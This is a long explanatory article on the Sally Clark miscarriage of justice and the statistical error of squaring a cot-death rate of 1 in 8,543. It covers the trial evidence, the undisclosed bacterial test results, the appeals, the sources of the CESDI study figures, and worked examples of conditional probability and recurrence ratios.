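# The Sally Clark case and the multiplication of dependent probabilities in court

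## The case and the probability it turned on

In November 1999, a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, Christopher and Harry. She served more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003. Statisticians still discuss the trial because a paediatrician gave evidence that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the probability of one such death, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent, and the deaths of two brothers in one household may well not be.

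Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after full investigation. Doctors diagnose it by exclusion, so a death found to have a cause, such as disease or assault, no longer counts as SIDS. Prosecutors used the probability against Clark but relied mainly on medical evidence, and her convictions were overturned chiefly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results that suggested an infection.

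### Two deaths

Clark lived in Wilmslow, Cheshire, with her husband Stephen, also a solicitor. Their first child, Christopher, died on the evening of 13 December 1996, aged 11 weeks, while his father was at an office party. Clark called an ambulance at 9.35 pm and was too distressed to unlock the door when it came, according to *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining her release.

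Dr Alan Williams, a pathologist accredited by the Home Office for suspicious deaths, carried out the post-mortem. He recorded small bruises and a slight split in the frenulum, the fold of tissue between the upper lip and the gum, and thought that attempts to revive the baby could have caused them. He also reported signs of infection in the lungs and gave the cause of death as a lower respiratory tract infection. The police did not treat the death as suspicious. After the cremation, only photographs and slides of lung tissue remained.

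Harry was born three weeks early, on 29 November 1997. Sally Clark received counselling and advice from Care of Next Infant (CONI), a British support programme for parents who have lost a baby to cot death. On the evening of 26 January 1998, when Harry was 8 weeks old, both parents were at home. Harry collapsed while Stephen Clark was out of the room preparing a bottle, and doctors at the hospital could not revive the baby.

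Williams also examined Harry. He reported bleeding in the eyes and around the spinal cord, tears in the brain and damage to two ribs, and concluded that someone had shaken the baby several times over several days. He then went back to Christopher's lung slides, which showed extensive fresh bleeding and haemosiderin, an iron-bearing residue left by an earlier bleed. He had not recorded the bleeding in 1996. Discussions with Michael Green, a professor of forensic pathology, and research published between the two deaths now led him to connect it with asphyxia. He abandoned infection as the cause of Christopher's death and suggested smothering. Police had arrested both parents in February 1998 on suspicion of murdering Harry. In April they arrested Clark over Christopher's death as well, and only she stood trial.

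### What the jury heard

*Murder* (2003), a case note, records the Crown's theory at Chester Crown Court that Clark had smothered Christopher and had shaken and suffocated Harry. Prosecutors argued that seven similarities went far beyond coincidence. The babies were close in age. Clark found both unconscious in the bedroom, allegedly in a bouncy chair. Both collapsed at about 9.30 in the evening, shortly after a successful feed. She was alone with each baby at the time. Her husband was away, or about to go away, for work. Each body showed signs consistent with earlier abuse, and others consistent with recent deliberate injury.

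The judges who reviewed this list in 2003 found most of it unpersuasive. Babies are at their most vulnerable in the first weeks of life, so two deaths at 8 and 11 weeks are unremarkable. Young children spend much of their time in their mother's sole care. Any family will have some loose coincidence involving the husband's working week, and no witness had suggested that his absences distressed Clark. Harry's vomiting at some stage before he died counted against the item about successful feeds, as did Williams's own report, which noted no evidence of a recent meal. That finding apparently never reached the jury. The two remaining items concerned injuries, and they counted only if the jury accepted the medical evidence behind them.

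Much of that evidence was in dispute. The hospital staff had not noticed Christopher's bruises, and Williams had not cut into the marks to confirm that they were bruises rather than changes after death. The photographs of the frenulum were too poor for anyone else to check his finding. The old blood in the lungs might have come from a nosebleed Christopher had about ten days before he died, while he was with his father in a London hotel. The Crown replied that a spontaneous nosebleed at that age would be extremely rare, and that this one was a sign of an earlier attempt at smothering.

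Some of the most important findings in Harry's case had weakened before the trial. Green had at first attached significance to bleeding inside the eyes, but shortly before the trial he met the defence's eye pathologist and accepted that the apparent bleeding was almost certainly the product of an error in preparing the slides. Dr Smith, a neuropathologist and Crown witness, found no brain tears that had unequivocally occurred before death. Mr Justice Davis, who reviewed the pathology in the High Court's *Williams v General Medical Council* (2007), recorded that a good deal of the emphasis had moved to the ribs by the time of the trial. X-rays of the ribs had shown no fracture. Williams relied on a small area of healing bone, but the defence doubted that it proved a break.

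The doctors' conclusions at trial, as the Court of Appeal later summarised them, were a good deal less uniform than the verdicts.

| Witness | Called by | Christopher | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Crown | Smothering a possibility | Shaking |
| Meadow | Crown | Not natural | Not natural |
| Green | Crown | Unascertained, though very probably not natural | Unascertained, could well not be natural |
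| Keeling | Crown | Unascertained | Unascertained |
| Smith | Crown | (no opinion summarised) | Unexplained by pathology, but in her opinion not natural |
| Berry | Defence | Unascertained | Worrying features, several of them disputed |
| Rushton | Defence | Unascertained | Unascertained |
| Whitwell | Defence | (no opinion summarised) | Unascertained |
| David | Defence, though a family court had appointed him | A rare lung disease or suffocation, both possible | Too little data to know |

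An "unascertained" death is one whose cause the pathologist cannot determine. Professor Berry told the jury that this could mean a natural death without explanation, an unnatural death that he could not detect, or a disease that he was "not clever enough" to recognise. Two of the Crown's own experts would have classed both babies' deaths as unascertained. But most of the doctors on both sides agreed that Harry's was not a true SIDS death. Without any sign of illness, that pointed towards an unnatural death.

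Professor Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, supplied the figure of 1 in 73 million. On 9 November 1999 the jury convicted Clark on both counts by 10 votes to 2, and the judge gave her two life sentences.

Her first appeal failed on 2 October 2000. The Herald's *Lawyer who killed her infant sons loses appeal against conviction* names the judges as Lord Justice Henry, Mrs Justice Bracewell and Mr Justice Richards. They accepted there had been an error over the statistics, but called the case against her "overwhelming" and were satisfied that the jury would have convicted anyway. The Independent's *Solicitor did kill baby sons, rules Court of Appeal* reports that they also gave weight to the babies' similar ages and the matching time of evening, and criticised Stephen Clark for giving untrue evidence about when he had come home on the night Harry died. Neither the judges nor the jury knew that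 a laboratory had found bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid.

### The undisclosed test results

Williams had taken swabs and samples during Harry's post-mortem and sent them for testing the same day. The laboratory grew *Staphylococcus aureus* from the stomach, lungs, bronchus, throat and cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord. The bacterium is common and often harmless, and it can spread between sites during a post-mortem, so most of these results may not have meant much. But cerebrospinal fluid is normally sterile, so finding the organism there was abnormal. The hospital thought the results unusual enough to send samples to the national reference laboratory at Colindale.

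In March 1998 Dr Wills, the hospital's microbiologist, wrote to Williams that the organism was "unlikely" to have contributed to the death, but he also remarked that a contaminant rarely spreads so widely. Williams considered the results, discounted them and told nobody in the case about them. He did not include them in his report, his three witness statements or his evidence, and the prosecution's lawyers did not know of them.

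The jury came close to learning about the bacterial results when, after Professor David had discussed abnormal results from Christopher's blood, the jurors sent a note asking whether there were blood tests for Harry. Prosecuting counsel told them, correctly, that the hospital had taken no sample for chemical analysis. Williams returned to the witness box and said that the blood taken at post-mortem had gone for toxicology and that some would have gone for viral studies. His answers were accurate but did not mention bacteria. The judges in 2003 found this omission remarkable. They did not think that he had knowingly helped to present a false case, but they rejected his explanation that he left out results he considered irrelevant to the cause of death, which they paraphrased as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". Davis later argued that Williams could reasonably believe that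 infection had played no part in the death, but that it was unreasonable for him to conclude, in a murder case, that no other expert could think it might have.

Clark's husband and others kept looking for evidence after the failed appeal, and the reports turned up in the records of the hospital where Harry died. Her lawyers took them to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the public body that can send a possible miscarriage of justice back to the Court of Appeal. The CCRC's *Clark, Sally*, a short official summary, dates her application to November 2001 and the referral to March 2002, but the judges dated the referral to 2 July 2002. It also describes the statistical evidence as central to the prosecution's case, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' view in 2003 that any finding of guilt was bound to depend on the medical evidence.

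At the second appeal, on 28 and 29 January 2003, the court heard one expert from each side on the bacteria. Professor Morris, a pathologist who had published widely on bacteria in sudden infant deaths, argued that an overwhelming staphylococcal infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. The fluid contained 80 nucleated cells per microlitre, many of them polymorphs, white blood cells that he regarded as diagnostic of inflammation. A contaminant that entered after death could not have caused inflammation. The protein level was markedly raised, and the bacteria from several sites belonged to the same strain, which was consistent with bacteria spreading through the blood while the baby was alive.

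Doctors whom the Crown had consulted suggested instead that the cells were there because blood from a haemorrhage had got into the fluid and caused irritation. Morris replied that there was about a pinhead-sized drop of blood. Harry had also seemed well about four hours before he died, and the fluid held roughly 80 times too many nucleated cells, relative to red cells, for an injury that recent.

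Dr Klein, a consultant in paediatric infectious diseases, disagreed. He described the symptoms and post-mortem findings he would expect from each of the three ways the infection might have killed Harry (meningitis, septicaemia and toxic shock), and found them missing. He told the court that the data "did not fit with anything I have ever seen". If a sample like this had come from one of his own patients, he said, he would have suspected contamination and asked for a repeat test. He also said the polymorphs might have been a reaction to trauma. In cross-examination he accepted that the combination of bacteria and polymorphs was very unusual, and that a non-classical reaction to the bacterium's toxins was possible.

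The judges found the two men equally impressive and said they would have struggled to choose between them. They did not have to, because an appeal court in England does not retry the case. In *Pendleton*, then a recent House of Lords decision, Lord Bingham had advised judges to ask whether the jury could reasonably have reached a different verdict if it had heard the fresh evidence. If so, the judges must treat the conviction as unsafe. The Crown thought Morris was mistaken but conceded that his was a respectable medical opinion. Jurors have to be sure of guilt, and a juror who thought infection was merely possible could not have been sure. The jury never had the chance to consider Morris's opinion, so the verdict on Harry could not stand.

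The court also quashed the conviction for Christopher's murder. The judges doubted that any jury hearing only the evidence about Christopher could have been sure of murder, since most of the doctors had called his death unascertained. Harry's death was the most likely reason the jury had been sure, and once Harry might have died naturally, the conviction over Christopher was unsafe too. The Crown did not seek a retrial, mainly because it was too late for the further tests that prompt disclosure would have led to. In its full reasons, published on 11 April 2003, the court added that the statistic would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if counsel had argued it fully.

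None of this established how the boys died. The Law Gazette's *Court of Appeal* reported that the microbiology indicated that Harry "probably" died of a bacterial infection, but the judges made no such finding. The pathologist Roger Byard (2004), in *Unexpected infant death*, attributed Harry's death to staphylococcal sepsis and classified Christopher's as undetermined. Byard had advised the defence, but he also thought that Harry's second rib did show a healing fracture, probably from compression of the chest in the weeks before death, and that the pinpoint haemorrhages on one eyelid were a concern, although sepsis can cause those too. Davis noted in 2007 that a significant body of experts still shared Williams's view of the bacteria, and expected that nobody would ever learn why either baby died.

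The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found both of the Crown's best-known witnesses, Williams and Meadow, guilty of serious professional misconduct. Davis upheld the finding against Williams, but the courts overturned the one against Meadow, finally by a majority of the Court of Appeal in October 2006, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006). Clark died at her home in Essex in March 2007, aged 42. The inquest that November attributed her death to accidental acute alcohol intoxication, according to the BBC's *Alcohol killed mother Sally Clark*. The coroner found no evidence that she had meant to kill herself. Her family believed she had never fully recovered from the miscarriage of justice.

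### Cards, dice and odds

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B given A). If you deal two cards from a shuffled pack of 52 without looking at the first, the chance that the second is an ace is 4 in 52, or 1 in 13. If you see that the first is an ace, three aces remain among the other 51 cards, and the chance drops to 1 in 17. Swapping the two events can change the probability. A king is certain to be a picture card, but a picture card has only a 1 in 3 chance of being a king.

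Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Two rolls of an ordinary die are independent, because a six on the first roll tells you nothing about the second. The two aces are not. To find the probability that two events both happen, whether or not they are independent, use the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For two aces this gives 1/13 × 1/17, or 1 in 221. The product rule is the shortcut for independent events:

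P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Multiplying the individual probabilities gives the right answer for rolling two sixes, which is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. For drawing two aces from a pack, it gives 1 in 169, which is too high because the pack has one fewer ace after the first draw.

Squaring the probability of one event can also give an answer that is too low. Suppose a box holds nine ordinary dice and one trick die with a six on every face. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it twice. The chance of a six on the first roll is 9/10 × 1/6 for the ordinary dice plus 1/10 × 1 for the trick die, or 1 in 4. The chance of two sixes is 9/10 × 1/36 plus 1/10 × 1, or 1 in 8. Squaring 1 in 4 gives 1 in 16, half the true value.

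The first six was evidence about which die your friend had drawn, so it raised the chance of another six from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 without changing the die itself. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a recurrence ratio of 2, where independence would give 1. The hidden die is a common cause, a factor that raises the probability of several events at once and so makes them dependent. If your friend showed you the die, the rolls would be independent. Statisticians call two events conditionally independent if they are independent once some further fact is known.

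Prior odds are how probable one explanation is relative to another before you count the specific evidence. Before the first roll, the odds that your friend is holding the trick die are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A six is certain with the trick die and has a probability of 1/6 with an ordinary one, so the ratio is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent that the die is the trick one. A second six raises the odds to 36 to 9, a probability of 80 per cent.

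You can multiply by 6 twice only because the rolls are independent, given which die is being rolled. If a second friend looks at the same roll and also calls out "six", you have learned nothing new, so the odds should not change.

The judges' objections to the Crown's list of similarities can be expressed as likelihood ratios. A mother who kills her baby is very likely to be alone with him at the time. But a mother at home with a small baby is alone with him for much of the day, so she is also quite likely to be alone with him if he dies naturally, and the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. Real injuries would have had a much higher ratio, but the evidence for many of them depended on Williams's examination. The judges observed that for each baby the jury had to be sure of Williams's evidence before they could draw any conclusion against Clark, and that a reason to doubt one of his findings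 also cast doubt on the rest.

The claim about cot deaths started from a published rate of one SIDS case per 8,543 live births in families with none of three listed risk factors, according to the statistician Philip Dawid's expert statement on the case. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths in a family like the Clarks was about 1 in 73 million.

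## Where the figure of 1 in 8,543 came from

Meadow took the rate of 1 in 8,543 from the CESDI study (Confidential Enquiry into Stillbirths and Deaths in Infancy), a government-funded investigation of sudden infant deaths in England between February 1993 and March 1996. Its report was unpublished at the time of the trial. Meadow was writing the preface, and he told the jury that no study of its kind in the country was larger or more reliable. Dawid, who criticised almost everything the court did with the figures, also thought the researchers had planned and carried out the study carefully.

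### The study and its table

SIDS had just become much rarer. In October 1991 the "Back to Sleep" campaign began advising British parents to lay babies on their backs, and the rate dropped from 1.7 per 1,000 live births in 1989 to 0.7 in 1994. Peter Blair, the study's main statistician, explained its aims in his doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Changing Risk Factors Associated with Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (1998). The researchers wanted to know which old risk factors still mattered after the fall and whether new ones had appeared, especially ones parents could change.

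The researchers began in three health regions, South Western, Yorkshire and Trent, and added Northern and Wessex in the third year. Nearly 18 million people lived in the five regions, and there were about 470,000 live births during the study. Of these babies, 456 died suddenly and unexpectedly. Review panels classed 363 of the deaths as SIDS, which is 0.77 per 1,000 births, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers analysed 325 of the SIDS deaths further.

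The researchers could not interview all 470,000 families, so they used a case-control design, which compares people who have suffered some event with similar people who have not. For each baby who had died, they chose the two next older and two next younger living babies, normally from the list of the same health visitor (a nurse who visits families with young children). Both sets of parents answered the same questionnaire, which filled more than 600 database fields.

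The final report sorted families by three factors that doctors could identify before the birth: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) reproduced the report's rates.

| Risk factors present | SIDS deaths per 1,000 live births | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
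| None | 0.12 | 1 in 8,543 |
| One | 0.62 | 1 in 1,616 |
| Two | 1.68 | 1 in 596 |
| All three | 4.67 | 1 in 214 |
| All families | 0.77 | 1 in 1,300 |

Clark's family had none of the three, so Meadow used the top row.

The risk with all three factors is about 40 times the risk with none. Individually, the factors multiplied the risk by 6.82, 4.29 and 3.32, and the product of those numbers is 97. The gap probably arises because the factors overlap. Smoking is more common in households without a wage, for example, so comparing smoking and non-smoking households also picks up some of the effect of poverty.

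### How many deaths lay behind the rate

A case-control study cannot produce a rate by itself, because the researchers decide how many living babies to include. One baby in five in the CESDI analysis had died, against 1 in 1,300 in the population. To estimate the rate for one type of family, you have to scale the overall rate:

rate for the type = overall rate × (its share of SIDS families ÷ its share of control families)

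The report did not explain how the researchers had calculated the 1 in 8,543, so Dawid, in *Sally Clark Appeal*, invented counts that would roughly fit, and called them "purely speculative". He supposed that 4 of the 325 SIDS families (1.2 per cent) and 100 of the 1,300 control families (7.7 per cent) had no risk factors. Dividing the first percentage by the second and multiplying by 0.77 gives about 0.12 deaths per 1,000 births, as in the table.

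The group had only four deaths, so two more or two fewer would have changed the rate by half. Dawid calculated that plausible values ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 per 1,000, or from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 3,100.

Squaring makes this uncertainty much worse. If the true rate was three times the published one, it was about 1 in 2,850, which squares to roughly 1 in 8 million instead of 1 in 73 million. (Dawid's own rounded answer was 9 million.) The error could also have gone the other way, since the lowest rate in his range squares to 1 in 625 million. The data could not support a figure as precise as 73 million.

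But four deaths was probably too low a guess. Campbell and colleagues used the prevalence of each factor in the CESDI data: 49 per cent of families had a smoker, 19 per cent a young mother with an earlier child, and 18 per cent no earned income. If the factors were independent, 34 per cent of families would have had none of them, and since they tend to occur together, the real share was probably higher. If that 34 per cent had a rate of 1 in 8,543, about 17 of the 325 SIDS deaths must have been in their group. Campbell and colleagues did not make this estimate, but with 17 deaths, a calculation like Dawid's gives a narrower range for the rate, about 0.07 to 0.19 per 1,000. Squaring the top of that range gives 1 in a little under 30 million. Sampling error could easily have more than halved the 73 million, but it probably could not have brought it down to 9 million.

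The control families lived in the same areas as the bereaved ones, and Campbell and colleagues warned that they might not represent the whole country. If they were poorer than average, too few of them would have been free of risk factors, and the true rate for families like the Clarks would be lower than 1 in 8,543. Correcting this error would have helped the Crown, but it was probably small. Blair compared the control families' occupations with the 1991 census and found a close match. For instance, 19.5 per cent of the controls were unemployed, against 18.3 per cent of families with a child aged one or under.

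### Picking the factors from the same data

The researchers used routine statistical methods to find the three factors that best predicted SIDS in their data, then calculated the rates from the same data. In any one sample, chance makes some factors look stronger than they are, and such a search tends to pick those factors. Dawid expected the table to classify other families less accurately, often much less so, and thought this extra uncertainty might "completely swamp" the sampling error.

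Blair's thesis provides a partial test. It used only the first two years of the study, with 195 SIDS families, and produced a somewhat different list: a mother under 26, three or more children, a low-skilled or unemployed household, and smoking during pregnancy. Both lists cover smoking, poverty and young mothers with several children, but the definitions and the age limit changed when more data were added. Blair then tested the earlier list on the third year's families. Those who met at least three of the four conditions made up 7.8 per cent of the population and 41.5 per cent of the SIDS families.

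So the broad pattern carried over to new families, which makes the worst version of Dawid's worry less likely. But Blair was testing how well the list identified high-risk families. That provides little evidence about the exact rate among low-risk families, which is the figure Meadow used.

### Which families are like the Clarks?

Meadow could have used the rate for all families. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, recalls that he gave the court both the overall rate of 1 in 1,300 and the rate of 1 in 8,500 for families with the Clarks' characteristics. Squaring 1 in 1,300 gives 1 in 1.7 million, so the choice of comparison group alone made the double death look more than 40 times rarer.

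It is legitimate to use what is known about a family when estimating a rate, but Dawid argued that any rate put to the jury should have reflected everything relevant about the Clarks, as far as possible, and not just three factors from one table. *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002) adds that all the facts the prosecution used moved the number in the same direction.

The most obvious factor left out of the figure is that both babies were boys. Boys account for nearly two-thirds of cot deaths but only about half of births, so a boy's risk is roughly 1.3 times the average. If that also holds in low-risk families, allowing for it in both deaths would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 43 million.

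Harry was also a second child. The table counted this as a risk only if the mother was under 27, but a longer scoring scheme in Blair's thesis scored the number of children separately from the mother's age. It gave 11 points to a family with two or three children, almost as many as the 12 for smoking in pregnancy, although a family needed 45 to count as high-risk. *Changes in background characteristics and risk factors among SIDS infants in England* found that both the excess of boys and the link with having earlier children were still present among English deaths in 2020.

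The amount of data limits how many details can be used to define a group. If only 17 SIDS families had none of the three factors, splitting them again by sex and birth order would leave a handful of deaths in each group, and one more split might leave none. Narrowing the group makes it resemble the Clarks more closely, but replaces a fairly reliable rate with one that is mostly noise. No study could have supplied a single correct rate for "a family like the Clarks", and the jury needed to know that the number depended on someone's choice of group.

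If the prosecution wanted to narrow the comparison to affluent non-smokers, it should also have done so for both explanations, murder as well as cot death. Joyce cites Home Office figures suggesting that fewer than 30 mothers a year kill their own child. In most of those cases the child has been poorly cared for, social services already know the family, the household is poor, or only one parent is around. None of this was true of the Clarks. Their comfortable, stable home made both cot death and murder less likely, but the jury heard a number only for cot death.

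### Whether the deaths were SIDS at all

A SIDS rate depends on how doctors label deaths. The CESDI panels graded the findings in each case from I (nothing significant) to III (a full and sufficient cause), and counted a death as SIDS unless something reached III. A death would therefore still count as SIDS if the baby had an infection that probably contributed but did not fully explain it. This line is hard to draw consistently. When three panels reviewed the same six cases in an audit, they agreed only 62 per cent of the time, and in one case a single panel considered the death explained while the other two called it SIDS. The sample is tiny, but the panels shared a set of rules, and ordinary death certificates are unlikely to be more consistent. The Office for National Statistics (2013) notes some evidence that coroners use "sudden infant death" and "unascertained" interchangeably, although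 pathologists reserve "unascertained" for deaths that do not meet the criteria for SIDS and whose cause remains in doubt.

If a CESDI panel had accepted Williams's original finding of infection as a full explanation, Christopher's death would have been among the 93 explained deaths and would not have counted towards the SIDS rate. Joyce even writes that the prosecution, the defence and the coroner never claimed he had died a cot death.

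Joyce's claim is too strong. The Court of Appeal recorded that the authorities treated the case as a cot death despite the finding of infection, and O'Sullivan reported in The Lawyer, two months after the verdict, that the defence had attributed both deaths to cot death. But Joyce is right that "cot death" fitted badly with the doctors' conclusions at the trial.

The jury had to decide whether the boys could have died naturally, and natural deaths include more than SIDS. A baby who dies of an infection has died naturally but is not counted in the 1 in 8,543. The rate for all 456 sudden deaths in the study was about 1 in 1,030, but that would not have been the right number either, because it includes accidents and injuries. The SIDS group may also include some undetected homicides.

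### The text that went with the table

The jury saw the table without the surrounding text, which lawyers on both sides had. In that text, the researchers explained that identifying high-risk families would help the health service deploy "scarce health care resources" and encourage safer habits. They did not suggest that anyone could use the rates to diagnose an unnatural death.

*Sudden Unexpected Deaths in Infancy: The CESDI SUDI Studies 1993–1996* also warned that its figures took no account of other factors that might run in families. It said that if a second SIDS death occurred, doctors should search for an inherited disorder and investigate the circumstances very thoroughly, but that it would be "inappropriate to assume maltreatment was always the cause". Meadow mentioned none of this in his evidence.

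But Meadow took the 73 million figure from the report. When prosecuting counsel asked whether the report had calculated the risk of two such deaths, he pointed to its penultimate paragraph, where O'Sullivan confirms the number appeared with several qualifications. Peter Fleming, a co-author of the report, told O'Sullivan that the prosecution had used the number out of context. He also objected to the use of unpublished data that other researchers had no chance to examine, and said that the barrister's questions had prevented a co-author from explaining the caveats in court.

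This was evidently Professor Berry, the defence witness and one of the study's four editors. The judges' account is less bleak than Fleming's. They recorded that Berry had called the squaring an illegitimate oversimplification and had pointed out the qualifications, so the jury heard some of the warnings, even if it never read them.

The researchers' own explanation was somewhat unclear. They wrote that since a family's risk factors generally stay the same, the risk to a later child after one SIDS death would range from 1 in 214 to 1 in 8,543. They added the caveat about other family factors only in the next sentence. Dawid called the passage misleading because a reader could easily conclude that a family like the Clarks faced the same 1 in 8,543 risk with a second child.

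## What squaring the figure assumed

When Meadow squared 1 in 8,543, he assumed that Harry's risk of cot death was still 1 in 8,543 after his brother had died that way. Nobody at the trial produced evidence for this assumption.

### Meadow's evidence

Meadow agreed with prosecuting counsel, Mr Spencer, that 1 in 8,543 was the risk of a single cot death in a family like the Clarks. Spencer then asked whether the CESDI report had calculated the risk of two by chance. "Yes, you have to multiply 1 in 8,543 times 1 in 8,543," Meadow said, giving the answer as approximately 1 in 73 million. The Court of Appeal noted that his voice seemed to be dropping at this point, so the jury heard the figure twice. He added that England, Wales and Scotland had about 700,000 live births a year, so two such deaths in a family would happen by chance "about once every hundred years".

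Spencer then asked whether, in addition to the 1 in 73 million, the two deaths had features that people would regard as suspicious in any event. Meadow replied, "I believe so." The question encouraged jurors to combine the disputed injuries with a probability that was already tiny.

In cross-examination Clark's barrister, Mr Bevan, put other research to Meadow that cast doubt on the 1 in 8,543. Meadow answered with a comparison to the Grand National, a steeplechase run each year near Liverpool. Imagine backing an 80-to-1 outsider and winning, he said, and the next year backing another horse at 80 to 1, and so on for four years running. Each time "it is still 80 to 1". (Odds of 80 to 1 mean a probability of 1 in 81, and four such wins have a probability of about 1 in 43 million, so the comparison slightly undershot his own figure.)

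According to LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, a judge who later considered this evidence found that Meadow was just explaining the statistic, not elaborating on it. That is fair regarding the size of the number, but the comparison also implied to the jury that the first event did not affect the odds of the next. Dawid recalls Meadow testifying that, after one SIDS death, the chance of another would be essentially the same as the chance of the first.

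According to Joyce, the squared figure in the CESDI report was conditional. If the deaths of siblings were not linked, because the researchers had already removed the largest known factors the siblings might share, squaring would give the chance of two deaths. Meadow gave the jury the squared figure without stating this condition.

He had also squared a cot death rate before he cited the CESDI one. The blog postmanpatel (2006) quotes his witness statement for the committal hearing, at which magistrates decided whether to send the case for trial. In it he supposed that such a death might happen to 1 in 1,000 infants and concluded that the chance of two in a family was one in a million. If the quotation is accurate, he was already using this method when he took a more exact rate from the CESDI report.

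### Racehorses and brothers

Separate runnings of the Grand National are nearly independent. Meadow specified a different horse each year, and bookmakers set new odds after seeing all the earlier results. An outsider that won last year will not start at 80 to 1 if it runs again, because the bookmakers have learned something about the horse.

Nobody had adjusted the odds of Harry's death to account for Christopher's. The 1 in 8,543 figure was a rate for all families without the three risk factors, and very few of those families had already lost a baby. The brothers also had the same parents, many of the same genes and the same home, so their risks were unlikely to be independent.

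Dawid thought it highly plausible that the brothers shared some unmeasured characteristic, genetic or environmental, that predisposed them to SIDS, and the Royal Statistical Society (2002) made the same point. If Christopher did die of SIDS, his death made it more probable that the family had such a characteristic, and so raised the probability that Harry would die too. This is true even if we don't know what the characteristic is, just as rolling a six makes it more probable that you have the trick die, even before you examine it.

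### How unequal risks produce repeat deaths

Suppose each family has its own risk, r, of losing a baby, and that r is the same for every baby in the family. Suppose also that two deaths in the family are independent once you know r. The chance that a particular family loses its first two babies is then r².

Suppose each family has its own risk, r, of losing a baby, and that risk applies independently to each baby. Across all families, the chance of losing the first baby is the average of r, and the chance of losing both is the average of r². The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless every family has the same risk. For example, if half of families have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and half have a risk of 3 in 1,000, the average is 2 in 1,000, which squares to 4 in a million. But the true chance of two deaths is the average of 1 in a million and 9 in a million, which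 is 5 in a million.

The difference is the variance, the average squared distance of r from m. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

variance = average of (r − m)² = average of r² − m²

The chance of two deaths is therefore m² + variance. Dividing by m gives the chance of a second death after a first, and dividing by m again compares that with the ordinary risk:

recurrence ratio = 1 + variance / m²

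A variance cannot be negative, so unequal risks can only raise the ratio above 1. In the example with two kinds of family, it is 1.25.

This calculation holds even if the first death has no effect on the second baby. High-risk families suffer more than their share of first deaths, so they are more common among bereaved families than in the general population. But the calculation assumes that a family's risk persists from one birth to the next. If families drew a new risk at random for each birth, the ratio would be 1 however unequal the risks were.

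Campbell and colleagues applied this reasoning to the families in the CESDI study. They combined the published rates with an estimate of how many families had each number of risk factors, and treated deaths as independent among families with the same number. Their figures imply the following shares.

| Risk factors | Share of families | SIDS deaths per 1,000 births | Share of first deaths | Share of double deaths |
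|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.12 | 6% | under 1% |
| One | 47.9% | 0.62 | 43% | 18% |
| Two | 16.5% | 1.68 | 40% | 45% |
| All three | 1.7% | 4.67 | 11% | 36% |

The average risk is 0.69 per 1,000. In 100 million families there would be about 69,000 first deaths, and 102 of those families would also lose their next baby. The risk after a first death is therefore 1.47 per 1,000, which makes the recurrence ratio about 2.1. The formula gives the same ratio, with a variance of 0.54 and an m² of 0.48 when risks are measured per 1,000.

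The average of 0.69 is a little below the 0.77 that the CESDI researchers observed. One likely reason is that the risk factors overlap, so more families fall in the highest-risk group than the model assumes.

They also tried other mixes of families. Doubling the odds of each risk factor raised the chance of a second death to 2.19 per 1,000, and halving them lowered it to 0.96. But the average risk moved in the same direction, so the recurrence ratio hardly changed. It works out at about 1.9 for the high-risk population and 2.3 for the low-risk one.

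Across the whole population, the three recorded factors alone make the probability of two deaths about twice the squared figure. Adding another persistent factor would increase this ratio, because it would split each group into families with different risks and so increase the variance in risk.

However, the ratio of 2.1 does not apply to the Clarks, because Meadow's rate already took the three factors into account. For families with none of these factors, Campbell and colleagues' model squares 1 in 8,543, as Meadow did.

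### Once every hundred years

Meadow got his figure of once every hundred years by dividing 73 million by 700,000 births a year, which gives 104. This is wrong even if 1 in 73 million is right for a family like the Clarks, because the 700,000 births include babies in families with one or more of the risk factors, and those babies have much higher risks.

Squaring the rate for all families gives 1 in 1.7 million, which would have meant one double cot death about every two and a half years. Campbell and colleagues' mix of families gives about 1 in a million, or one every 17 months.

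He could also have kept the 73 million and counted only births in families with no risk factors, to which it applied. About a third of families had none, so there would be about 237,000 such births a year and one double cot death among them every 300 years. That sounds worse for Clark, but the calculation would have been consistent. From the calculation he gave, a juror could have concluded that the last double cot death anywhere in Britain was probably in the nineteenth century.

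Joyce reports that the Foundation for the Study of Infant Death, a charity, was hearing of one or two cases a year. That rate is hard to reconcile with one case a century, although some of the deaths may have had undiscovered causes and the charity's figure does not show how many of the families were low-risk.

Meadow made another mistake, which worked in Clark's favour. He counted every birth as if it completed a pair, but a first baby has no older sibling. If half of all births are first babies, each of these intervals doubles, and the model's 17 months becomes nearly three years. The model would then predict fewer cases than the charity was hearing of. This might be because families share risks missing from the CESDI table, or because some of the reported deaths were not SIDS. Families with three or more children would explain a little of the gap.

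### Risks that the rate leaves out

Squaring 1 in 8,543 is correct if the rate already reflects every risk factor that the two babies share. The deaths are then conditionally independent, meaning that knowing Christopher had died would not change the estimate of Harry's risk.

Campbell and colleagues wrote that the risk of two deaths is the product of the individual risks if researchers have identified all the risk factors, but they did not think anyone had. Their model predicted slightly fewer repeat deaths than occurred in a large group of bereaved families. They took this as a sign of unknown factors, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that nobody could say how much a first death raises the risk for a given family.

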